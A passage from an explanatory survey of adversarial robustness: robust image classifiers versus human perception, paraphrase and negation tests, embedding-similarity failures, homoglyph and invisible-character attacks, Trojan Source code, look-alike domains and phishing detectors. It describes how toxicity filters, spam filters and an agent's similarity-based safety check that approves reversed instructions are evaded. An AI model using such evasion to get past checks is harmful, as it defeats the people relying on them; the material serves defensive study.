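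Perturbations made with a robust network have a much stronger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), 119 people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of up to 30, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20 brightness steps. Random noise of this size doesn't normally stop people from recognising a picture, and perturbations computed from an ordinary ResNet-50 had hardly any effect either. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal.

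The researchers could also choose in advance which animal people should see in the altered image. People picked that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the animal, with the same limit on how much the image could change, did not produce this effect. The disruption also did not depend on haste, since viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds gave similar results.

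The alterations seem to have changed what participants saw rather than just what they guessed, although participants had no "none of these" option and never had unlimited time. If the altered dog looks like a cat to people, its true label has changed. But the perturbation budget was ten times the one used to train the network, so the experiment doesn't show that labels change within the training budget.

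### Pictures that split robust classifiers

Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that robust networks respond to some of the same features as people, but they don't show that the two draw the same boundaries between categories. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed a stricter test, which uses pictures that two classifiers label differently. A person can't agree with both, so each answer counts against at least one classifier.

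Reznik and colleagues applied this test to four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and searched for lists that produced strong disagreement. If the aim was for the first classifier to answer "lion" and the second "race car", the search minimised:

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

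Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to those labels. The sum is close to zero only when both classifiers are confident in their different answers. Each round of the search tested 22 candidates, and the best ones guided the next round. The search produced 1,008 pictures, covering all six pairs of classifiers and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

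| Classifiers | Pictures | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to make the pictures | Those designed to split the classifier from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four | Those designed to split two other classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |

The average of the first row had to be 50%, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers match human judgement. Suppose two classifiers label a picture "lion" and "race car", and seven out of ten people choose "lion". The first classifier agrees with people 70% of the time and the second 30%. The two figures add up to 100% for every picture, whatever people answer, and each of the four classifiers took part in the same number of contests.

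With real participants, no contest between classifiers differed significantly from an even split, and the most uneven one was 57.9% to 42.1%. A classifier that shared people's boundaries would have beaten its rivals easily. In simulations where the answers followed one classifier's preferences, with realistic variation between people, that classifier reached 85.5–87.9% agreement.

Human inconsistency doesn't explain why the classifiers often disagreed with people. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw a picture matched an individual's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers agreed with them 45.3–54.5% of the time.

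The 17 other classifiers are a fairer comparison, because nobody had designed the pictures to mislead them and nothing forced their average to be 50%. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing between the two options would give 50% agreement, so the classifiers were a little over halfway between chance and the rate at which people agreed with one another. The pictures were artificial and designed to be difficult for robust networks, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be smaller.

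### Does robust training make networks more human?

Reznik and colleagues tested only robust classifiers, so their results can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to human judgement or moved them further from it. Other experiments compare robust networks with ordinary ones, and most favour robust training. In *Controversial stimuli*, which used digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, people tended to agree with the robust network over the ordinary one.

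Feather and colleagues first adjusted noise until a network responded to it as it did to a photograph, then repeated the test with adversarially trained networks. People recognised the resulting images more often than those from ordinary networks, but still not reliably when the match was at a late stage of the network. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not make the images more recognisable. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also found that people were better at recognising pictures that a robust network treats as equivalent than pictures that a standard network treats as equivalent.

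*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) provides evidence from the brain as well. The researchers used network models to compute subtle changes to images that pushed the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of the primate brain towards target patterns.

In the handwritten-digit experiments, by contrast, the defended networks missed more real changes of digit than an undefended one. One difference is that training allowed far larger perturbations for the digits than for the ImageNet classifiers. Robust training may remove some unhelpful sensitivities when the perturbations are small and suppress useful ones when they are large, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

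Reznik and colleagues offer a simpler reason why a robust network can resemble human vision in some tests and still disagree with people about categories. Adversarial training specifies the right answer only for images very close to the training photographs. The team's generated pictures lie further away, where the training does not directly constrain the boundaries between categories.

If that is right, classifiers that score higher on the same robustness test won't necessarily agree more with people, and the available comparisons support this. Among the 17 additional classifiers, robust accuracy did not predict agreement with human answers. Feather and colleagues compared 25 adversarially trained networks and found no significant link between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its images.

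Reznik and colleagues suggest using classifiers that learn what images of each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, such classifiers predicted human answers better than the study's conventional ones. But the ABS defence also models how each digit looks, and it did worse than an undefended network on the digits that people had relabelled. Nobody has yet shown that the approach brings category boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

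## Sentences that share their words but not their meaning

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same six words but describe opposite journeys. The Jaccard score, a common measure of word overlap, is the number of distinct words two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Here it is 6/6 = 1, the highest possible score. "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the first phrase but scores only 0.57 against it, because the two share four of seven distinct words.

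A classifier that only counts words can't tell the two opposite journeys apart, however much training it gets. It turns each sentence into a list of counts, one for each word, and both sentences produce the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). No later step can recover the difference, just as no later step in a network can separate two images that produce the same numbers at an earlier stage.

### Training on scrambled sentences

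A model that uses word order can learn the difference, but ordinary training data may rarely require it to. Quora Question Pairs, a standard collection of 400,000 question pairs from the Quora website, has only about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, and in 80% of those the two questions mean the same thing. A model trained on this collection can do well by treating questions with the same words as having the same meaning.

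Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset in which that assumption often fails:

1. A program labels the words in a real sentence by type, such as adjective or place name.
2. It rearranges words of the same type and uses a language model to pick the most natural result. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"
3. People correct or reject unnatural sentences.
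4. Five people judge whether the original and the new sentence mean the same thing. The researchers keep the pair if at least four agree.

Swapping words usually changed the meaning, so the researchers also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back to get more pairs with the same meaning. This often changed the word order but rarely the meaning. The dataset has 108,463 pairs, 12,665 from Quora and the rest from Wikipedia.

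The table shows the accuracy of three models on Quora questions. BERT is a language model from 2018.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | PAWS pairs, before training on any | PAWS pairs, after training on some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM, which reads words in order but encodes each sentence separately | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| BERT, which reads both sentences together | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

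The two sentences mean the same thing in about 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS, so a program that always answered "same" would score about 31%. BERT did little better at first. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its score to 85.0% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary pairs. The word-counting model hardly improved, even though it also counted pairs of neighbouring words and so had some information about word order.

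Newer language models do better still. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two open models that are small by current standards, on PAWS and other tasks. The models' F1 scores on PAWS, which count both missed paraphrases and false ones, were between 92.9 and 94.3 out of 100. The researchers also gave the models a diagram of each sentence's meaning, showing who does what to whom. This made no significant difference on PAWS, probably because the models could already work it out from the words.

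Nguyen and colleagues describe these scores as near saturation. In 2019, individual annotators agreed with the majority on about 96–98% of the PAWS pairs that the researchers kept, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, in Inspect Evals' *PAWS*, part of the UK government's open collection of tests for language models, two sentences are labelled as paraphrases although one says that some districts "correspond" to older ones and the other that they "roughly correspond". But the two models had been trained on PAWS pairs, so their scores show that they can learn the distinction, not that they would make it without such training.

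### Fickle and obstinate models

PAWS mainly tests whether a model notices that the meaning has changed. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested language models for both kinds of error. They call sensitivity errors "fickle", because the answer changes too easily, and invariance errors "obstinate".

They looked for fickle errors by replacing any number of words with synonyms, and for obstinate errors by replacing a single word with its antonym. For example, BERT correctly recognised "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a similar question. It changed its answer to "not a duplicate" when "digital" became "digitized", but still answered "duplicate" when "difference" became "sameness", and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

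A program can make these swaps automatically, but it can't guarantee their effect on the true label. "Race" and "competition" are synonyms in some contexts, but swapping them in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning. An antonym can also leave the true label unchanged. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that we should do something outdoors, and it still does if "great" becomes "bad". Chen and colleagues left out the types of sentence pair for which an antonym was least likely to change the label, but some of the answers they counted as obstinate errors may still be correct.

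The table gives their results for BERT on natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, false or neither.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary adversarial training (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
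| Certified training (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that standard adversarial training can make obstinate errors more common, but in this test ordinary adversarial training hardly affected them. The increase came from SAFER, which randomly swaps words for synonyms throughout training and gives a stronger guarantee of robustness. SAFER also increased obstinate errors in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and in both models on the Quora questions. Ordinary adversarial training reduced these errors in BERT on the Quora questions and slightly increased them in RoBERTa.

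The researchers blame the same mismatch between distance and meaning that causes trouble with images. Their method of choosing synonyms may also have contributed. They used each word's nearest neighbours among word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words appear. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so some of the "synonyms" may have been antonyms, in which case training would have taught the model to ignore the difference between opposites.

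Balanced adversarial training uses both kinds of swap. It compares the network's internal representation of a sentence x with those of a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a, and adds this term to the loss:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is a distance between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that worked best near 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3, the term is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Training lowers it by moving the synonym version closer and the antonym version further away.

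With this method, BERT made fewer errors of both kinds than after ordinary training, and its accuracy on unaltered pairs did not fall. But it was more vulnerable to synonym attacks than after either one-sided defence. The digit classifier that Rauter and colleagues trained on both kinds of altered image similarly lost some protection against small changes. Training and testing also used the same kind of antonym swap, so the result doesn't show how well the model would detect other changes in meaning.

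### Edits by people who know the task

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples by hand, usually changing the correct answer. The experts did this without checking how a model responded, so that the edits would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses. In one example, the model sees two photographs and a sentence saying that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. The sentence becomes false if an expert changes "two" to "three", changes "dogs" to "cats", or replaces the photograph.

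The original example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit for a set only if it gets every example in it right. Suppose each set contains one true sentence and one false one. A model that ignores the edit will give the same answer to both, so it will get 50% of the sentences right but none of the sets.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Most examples took one to three minutes to edit, so 1,000 of them took about a week of one person's work. The table shows the results for four of the datasets.

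| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a film review is positive | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Check a sentence against two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Decide which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Set sizes differ between tasks, and larger sets are harder to get completely right, so the last column doesn't rank the tasks by difficulty.

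The last task concerns sentences such as "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". In the first, the "with" phrase describes the eating, and in the second it describes the spaghetti. The program had scored 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure, but it seldom changed its answer when an edit changed which word the phrase belonged to. Such errors are hard to find with an ordinary test set, because it rarely contains two sentences that differ only in the relevant phrase.

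The researchers tested themselves on four tasks, and in three of them they did nearly as well on the edited examples as on the originals. On film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after. In the fourth task it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, while the model's fell by 15 points. So the models didn't fail mainly because the edited examples were harder or unclear. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method works for any model. Gardner and colleagues point out that although failing a contrast set reveals a fault, passing one doesn't prove that the model understands every similar case.

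### Comparing texts through embeddings

In all these tests, the model can read everything relevant to its answer together. Many systems instead turn each text separately into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and then calculate how close the embeddings are. This takes much less computation for large collections, because a program can store the embeddings and compare a new text with all of them using simple arithmetic. Programs that search for documents to help a language model answer a question often work this way.

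The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists a and b when we treat them as arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

|a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Arrows that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0.

Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding reflect a sentence's topic and wording, and the third is positive for an instruction to do something and negative for an instruction not to.

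| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Give the patient the drug | (4, 3, 1) | 1 |
| Do not give the patient the drug | (4, 3, −1) | (16 + 9 − 1) / 26 = 0.92 |
| Administer the medicine | (5, 0, 1) | (20 + 0 + 1) / 26 = 0.81 |

The embedding records the negation in the sign of the third number. But that number is small, so it affects the similarity less than the change of wording does. Real embeddings often have 1,000 to 4,000 numbers, and individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

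### Does negation register?

People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the first sentence with the second and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as closer in meaning, and the ninth gave both the same score.

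That example is worse than average. Cao repeated the comparison with many sentence pairs that people had rated very similar, and the models put the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated mostly similar, the negation was closer about half the time.

In a harder test, the model chooses among three candidate paraphrases that combine negations with antonyms. It has to recognise, for example, that "not cold" is closer in meaning to "hot" than "not hot" is. Two older models scored 33% on average, the same as guessing. Eight newer ones averaged 59%, and the best, built from a language model with 7 billion weights, reached 82%.

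Cao improved these scores without retraining the models, by giving more weight to the numbers that best separate paraphrases from negations. In the drug example, tripling the third number lowers the opposite instruction's similarity from 0.92 to 0.47 and raises the paraphrase's from 0.81 to 0.85. In the real test, weights learned from only 200 examples raised the newer models' average from 59% to 74%. The embeddings therefore already contained the information, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

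Retraining the embedding model can have a larger effect. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a widely used model, to compare other sentences with "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" had a similarity score of 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" had only 0.78. After they trained the model on sentences that a language model had negated or hedged with words such as "probably", the first score fell to 0.39 and the second rose to 0.85.

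They also tested the models on a search task with two documents and two queries that differ in a negation. A model succeeds only if it picks the right document for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but the original model succeeded only 8.1% of the time. A model that ignores the negation tends to pick the same document for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong. Retraining raised the success rate to 40.6%, but the average score on 56 general datasets fell from 58.8 to 57.1, and the score on ordinary search from 43.1 to 35.8. Truong and colleagues found that more of this training improved the handling of negation but weakened other abilities.

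Language models can score about 94 on PAWS even though embedding models do badly on such tests. According to *Computation Over Geometry* (2026), this is because models work out whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing by reading them together, and the answer isn't already in the sentences' separate embeddings. The 2019 results fit this explanation, since BERT, which read both sentences together, gained much more from PAWS training than the BiLSTM, which encoded them separately.

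### A safety check that approves opposites

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use a similarity threshold as a safety check. If an instruction is rewritten along the way, a program compares the embeddings of the old and new versions and raises an alarm only if their similarity is below a fixed value. Some systems use the same kind of check to decide whether a document is redundant or whether an answer is correct.

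In August 2026, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited one such check in a working system. The check raised an alarm when the cosine similarity between two versions of a text fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 test edits, each of which changed the meaning of an instruction. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

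The threshold was too low, since all 56 harmful edits scored at least 0.83. But raising it would not have fixed the problem, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, well within the range of the harmful edits. Frias measured performance by averaging the share of harmful edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites approved, so approving everything scores 50%. No threshold scored above 58%, even when chosen using the test data. The check did worst on changes to quantities and on edits that weakened "must" to "should", and somewhat better on negation.

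Frias also measured how far an instruction's embedding moved when the instruction was reversed and when it was faithfully restated. Across nine embedding set-ups and 20 starting texts, the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 cases. But the reversals kept most of the original words, with an average Jaccard score of about 0.72, while the restatements kept very few, with an average of about 0.06. Because the comparison mixed the effect of meaning with that of wording, it does not by itself show that embeddings fail to capture negation.

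To separate them, Frias used four versions of each starting text:

| | Many of the same words | Few of the same words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Close paraphrase | Distant paraphrase |
| **Opposite decision** | Close reversal | Distant reversal |

Comparing versions within the same column keeps word overlap roughly constant. Frias made 36 such comparisons, covering both columns, two tasks and nine embedding set-ups. In 29 of them, the reversal moved the embedding more than the paraphrase did.

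This undermines the claim that embeddings are blind to negation, but it doesn't make the threshold safe. In real use, people often reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by changing many words, so the program has to make the unmatched comparison. The best threshold also depended on how many words the two texts shared, which a check based only on cosine similarity doesn't measure. Across the nine set-ups, two tasks and five thresholds from existing software and advice, the average of the two success rates never exceeded 70%, and the median was 52.5%.

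The choice of embedding model still matters. Given a reversal and a paraphrase with the same high word overlap, the two best set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79–90% of the time. The audited system's set-up did little better than chance on one of the two tasks and worse than chance on the other. But switching to a better embedding model did not fix the check. Another attempted fix, which took word overlap into account, scored 75% on the texts used to develop it but only 53% on texts written separately.

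The audit is small, with ten starting texts for each task, labels from one person and one working system, so it can't show how common such failures are. But it does show that a similarity threshold can miss the changes it is meant to catch. Frias recommends against relying on a threshold alone to decide whether two texts agree, and recommends testing any such check on texts its developers didn't write.

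### When the similarity check blames the wrong model

Researchers who attack language models often use similarity scores too. A sensitivity example has to keep its true label, but instead of asking people about every altered sentence x', an automated attack often relies on a score from another model, S, and a threshold t:

f(x') ≠ f(x) and S(x, x') ≥ t

If S fails to detect a change in meaning, the attack will count a correct answer as an error. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier correctly labels "Two men are sitting down" as true given "Two bearded men sit side by side". The attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down". The classifier now labels the sentences as contradictory, which is also correct, but the two versions of the second sentence have a similarity score of 0.93, so the attack counts this answer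 as an error.

Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial examples because they fool the model that measures similarity, whatever the classifier outputs. Attacks that use only typos or look-alike characters with different codes can avoid the problem because they don't need a similarity model.

To estimate how common these cases are, Morris ran two kinds of attack. One used synonyms to fool classifiers, with a similarity model checking the meaning. The other attacked the similarity model itself by replacing at least three words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score above the threshold. At any threshold, the synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attacks. Morris concludes that most reported adversarial examples are probably real errors by the classifier.

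The comparison doesn't show what share of reported errors are false, because the two attacks followed different rules. Human judgements give a more direct estimate. In studies that Morris cites, people judged that about 65% of the altered sentences from two well-known attacks had kept their meaning. A changed answer on the remaining third or so isn't necessarily a mistake.

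## Look-alike characters, domain names and web pages

A computer stores text as numbers and displays them as letters. People read the letters, while spam filters, search engines and translation programs process the numbers. Different numbers can produce letters that look the same, so someone can change what a program receives without changing what a reader sees. Similarly, visitors judge a web page mostly by how it looks, but the browser connects to whatever site the address specifies.

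An edit that readers can't see doesn't affect a sentence's true label, whereas swapping in a synonym can alter its meaning. If a classifier changes its answer after an invisible edit, it has made a sensitivity error.

### From character codes to a label

Nearly all modern digital text uses Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number called a code point. Latin "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic "а" used in Russian is U+0430. Most fonts draw the two identically. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs.

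As Di Cristofaro (2025) explains in *Data interference*, a program that displays text reads the stored bits, works out which code points they represent, and draws the shape the font supplies for each one. A text classifier splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and looks up the numbers it has learned for each token, without using the shapes.

The table follows the word "cash" through a simple spam filter. The codes and bytes are real, but the tokens and scores are invented.

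| Step | Ordinary word | With Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | cash | cаsh |
| Code points | U+0063, U+0061, U+0073, U+0068 | U+0063, U+0430, U+0073, U+0068 |
| Stored bytes | 63 61 73 68 | 63 D0 B0 73 68 |
| Tokens | cash | c, а, sh |
| Spam score of the word | 2.0 | 0.1 + 0.0 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Score with the rest of the message (−0.5) | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Probability of spam | 82% | 43% |
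| Label | Spam | Not spam |

The filter has learned from many messages that "cash" is suspicious, but its training messages hardly ever contained these three fragments together. Some systems replace anything outside their vocabulary with a single marker for unknown text, which loses even more information. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen, can also split a word into unfamiliar pieces.

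In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) found that Google Translate correctly rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal", but gave the Russian word for "father" when they used a look-alike Cyrillic letter in the input.

### Effects on text classifiers

Boucher and colleagues tested hidden changes on eight language systems, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft. They limited each attack by the number of hidden changes, from one to five, rather than by a distance between pixels. An automatic search tried different placements and kept those that did the most damage, using only the system's outputs.

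In one example, a classifier's toxicity score for an insulting sentence fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the sentence looked the same on screen. Across 250 toxic sentences, hidden changes reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. The researchers also tried to force particular answers from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With five changes, they succeeded up to 80.0% of the time. With no changes, they would have succeeded about 33% of the time, because one of the three possible target answers is the one the model normally gives.

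The damage depends on how a system prepares its text. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the models that recognise names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these systems either discard such characters or were trained on text that contained them.

In October 2026, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, reported how homoglyphs affected a program that detects machine-written English.

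| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Machine-written texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 87% |
| 10% | 30 | 68% |
| 20% | 60 | 59% |
| 30% | 89 | 59% |

The detector was unreliable even on unaltered text. At its normal setting it labelled 76.3% of research abstracts written by people as machine-written, and a program that flags most formal writing will also flag a lot of machine text. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts. The paper also reports that the detector ranked machine text above human text perfectly in every subject area, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's failure to find a threshold that worked. The fall from 100% to 59% is still informative because only the character codes changed, not the wording.

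A change that works in a laboratory may not survive transmission. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending altered text messages to an Android phone and an iPhone, over ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted characters that reverse the display order.

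All the spam filters tested, including phone apps and online services that people use, were vulnerable to altered messages. The three phone apps missed between 8% and 27% of spam even when it was unaltered.

Adversarial training helped only partly. When Salman and colleagues trained a filter on some kinds of alteration, it resisted similar ones almost completely but remained much weaker against homoglyphs left out of its training. This is consistent with how text is split into tokens, since learning to recognise "ca$h" teaches a filter nothing about the tokens that a Cyrillic letter produces.

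Combining filters that split text differently worked better, especially when a message counted as spam if any one filter flagged it. But this rule also increases false alarms. If three filters each wrongly flag 2% of legitimate messages independently of one another, together they will flag 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%. Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for different traffic, since wrongly blocking a bank's login code does more harm than letting an advertisement through.

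Current chatbots can often interpret text correctly despite such changes. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) altered several parts of a textbook mathematics question, and ChatGPT and Gemini still answered it correctly. The researchers suspect that the models recognised the question from their training data and filled in the damaged parts. The models could not always do this with other questions.

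A model that fills in text from memory can also make an invariance error. The original statement, that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is always irrational, is true. The researchers deleted the word "rational", which made the statement false, since √2 × √2 = 2. The models put the missing word back and still answered "true".

### Code that looks different from what runs

In the examples so far, the software was wrong and the person was right, but source code, the text that programmers write, can mislead the person instead. What a program does depends on the stored characters, not on how they look on a screen, so a reviewer can approve code that does something different from what it appears to do.

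In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson wrote programs that made sense both in the order displayed on screen and in the order stored in the file, but did different things in each. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so documents that mix them with English need invisible control characters to set the display order. These characters can make text stored as "abc" appear as "cba". A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, follows the stored order, so the program it produces can differ from the one displayed.

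In one of their examples, the code on the screen appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100. When the program runs, the balance stays at 100, because an instruction to stop early is displayed as part of a comment, a note for human readers that the compiler skips.

The attack worked in all 12 programming languages they tested. In ten of those languages, they also created two functions that both appeared to be called "sayHello", one with a Latin "H" and one with a Cyrillic "Н". A reviewer who sees a call to a familiar function might not notice that the program runs a different one.

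Boucher and Anderson warned 19 software suppliers before publishing the attack in 2021, and nine committed to a fix. The code-hosting site GitHub now warns readers about the control characters, and the Rust language's compiler rejects them unless the programmer writes them as visible codes. The Java team considered the attack a problem for text editors, not for the language.

To see whether anyone had already used the technique, GitHub searched more than a billion sets of code changes for control characters that were not properly closed. It found 7,444 sets that matched, but 98.8% were false positives. Some contained real right-to-left text, and the researchers suspect that programming tools inserted the characters in most of the others. The remaining 1.2% used similar techniques, for example to make code hard to read, but not necessarily to cause harm.

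The search had a false-positive rate of 98.8%, but it flagged only about seven in every million sets of changes, so few programmers would ever see a warning. Those who write in Arabic or Hebrew would see one more often, so Boucher and Anderson suggest allowing text-direction control characters as long as each one is properly closed.

### Cleaning up the text

One defence is to convert characters into a standard form before they reach a classifier. Unicode defines such conversions, known as normalisation. For example, "é" can be encoded as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and normalisation converts both to the same encoding. A broader version, NFKC, also converts decorative characters, such as the double-struck "𝔸" used in mathematics, into ordinary letters.

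Unicode normalisation doesn't solve the homoglyph problem, because Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" are different letters that look alike. In Creanga and Dinu's test, 41% of altered texts evaded the detector both before and after NFKC normalisation.

The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that people could mistake for one another, and a program can use them to replace each group of look-alikes with a single character. When Creanga and Dinu converted common look-alikes to Latin letters, evasion fell from 41% to 2%. But no list can be complete, because resemblance depends on the font. Some look-alikes also involve more than one letter, as when "rn" looks like "m".

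The same conversion can damage text in other languages. The Russian word "мама" ("mum") contains two Cyrillic "а"s. If a program replaces them with Latin ones, the word mixes two alphabets, and a Russian classifier receives the same kind of broken tokens an attacker would produce. Creanga and Dinu tested only English, so their result doesn't measure this damage. A program can reduce the harm by converting only words that already mix alphabets, or by using the converted copy for comparisons and keeping the original.

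Even mixed text is often not meant to deceive, because people use look-alike and decorative characters on social media for style. Di Cristofaro cites a short sentence with emojis and unusual letters. A person would count eight items in it, but one text-analysis tool counted nine and two others counted 13.

Deleting invisible characters is simple and stops attacks that depend on them, but some of these characters have a purpose. Persian spelling uses one to keep certain letters from joining, and many emojis use another to combine symbols. The woman juggling emoji, for instance, joins a juggling person to a female sign, and without the joiner the two appear separately.

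A more general defence is to draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the model receives roughly what a person sees. Boucher and colleagues tried this on a translation system with 500 altered sentences for each type of attack. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used homoglyphs.

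OCR sometimes misreads ordinary text, and in one test it lowered the quality score for translations of unaltered sentences by 6.2%. It also takes extra computation. If two letters look identical in the chosen font, the OCR program has to choose between them based on the surrounding text. Choosing the Latin letter is usually right in an English sentence, but the choice is harder in a sentence that mixes English and Russian.

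### Look-alike domain names

Web addresses rely on the same codes. When someone opens paypal.com, the browser looks up the name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, to find the computer it belongs to. The directory compares codes, so someone else can own a name that looks the same.

Look-alike domain names can be made without Unicode. In July 2000, scammers registered a version of paypal.com with a capital "I" in place of the final lowercase "l", and used it to collect passwords. Some browsers now display addresses in lowercase, which turns that name into the visibly different "paypai.com".

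Domain names in other alphabets made many more look-alikes possible. The domain name system was built for a small set of basic characters, so software converts other names into those characters with a scheme called Punycode. If both "a"s in paypal.com are Cyrillic, the converted name is xn--pypl-53dc.com. The prefix "xn--" marks a converted name, "pypl" is the ordinary letters, and "53dc" records which characters are missing and where they go.

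The browser then has to decide which version to show. Boucher and colleagues report that most browsers show the Punycode version of this name, which warns the user that something is odd. Showing Punycode for every name would be simpler, but it would make legitimate Russian or Chinese addresses unreadable. A common rule is therefore to show the original characters only if they come from one script, or from scripts that normally appear together, as in Japanese.

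That rule catches the false paypal.com, which mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, but not a name written entirely in Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, so some browsers also compare new names with those of well-known sites. The Punycode version can also mislead people. Boucher and colleagues point out that xn--google.com is the converted form of four unrelated Chinese characters, although a user might notice only the word "google".

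### When resemblance is the evidence

A phishing page imitates a trusted site to collect passwords or other private information. Close resemblance to a bank's site is a reason for suspicion if the address isn't the bank's, whereas a good classifier should rely on what the picture resembles when it labels the panda photograph.

Reference-based detectors use this idea. They keep a list of well-known brands with their logos and genuine domains, and check a page in three steps:

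1. Identify the brand that the page appears to show.
2. Look up the domains that belong to that brand.
3. Compare them with the page's actual address.

We can write the rule as follows, where b is the brand that the detector recognises and D(b) is the set of genuine domains for that brand:

flag the page if b is on the list and the page's domain is not in D(b)

*Phishpedia*, a widely studied detector, does the first step by finding logos in a screenshot and comparing them with the logos on its list. If it recognises PayPal's logo on a page at example.net, it flags the page. This method works even on an exact copy of PayPal's login page, because a closer copy makes the brand easier to recognise.

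Each step can fail.

| Step | Phishing pages it can miss | Genuine pages it can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the brand | The page has no logo, the detector doesn't recognise the logo, or the brand isn't on the list | A shop displays the logo of a payment company |
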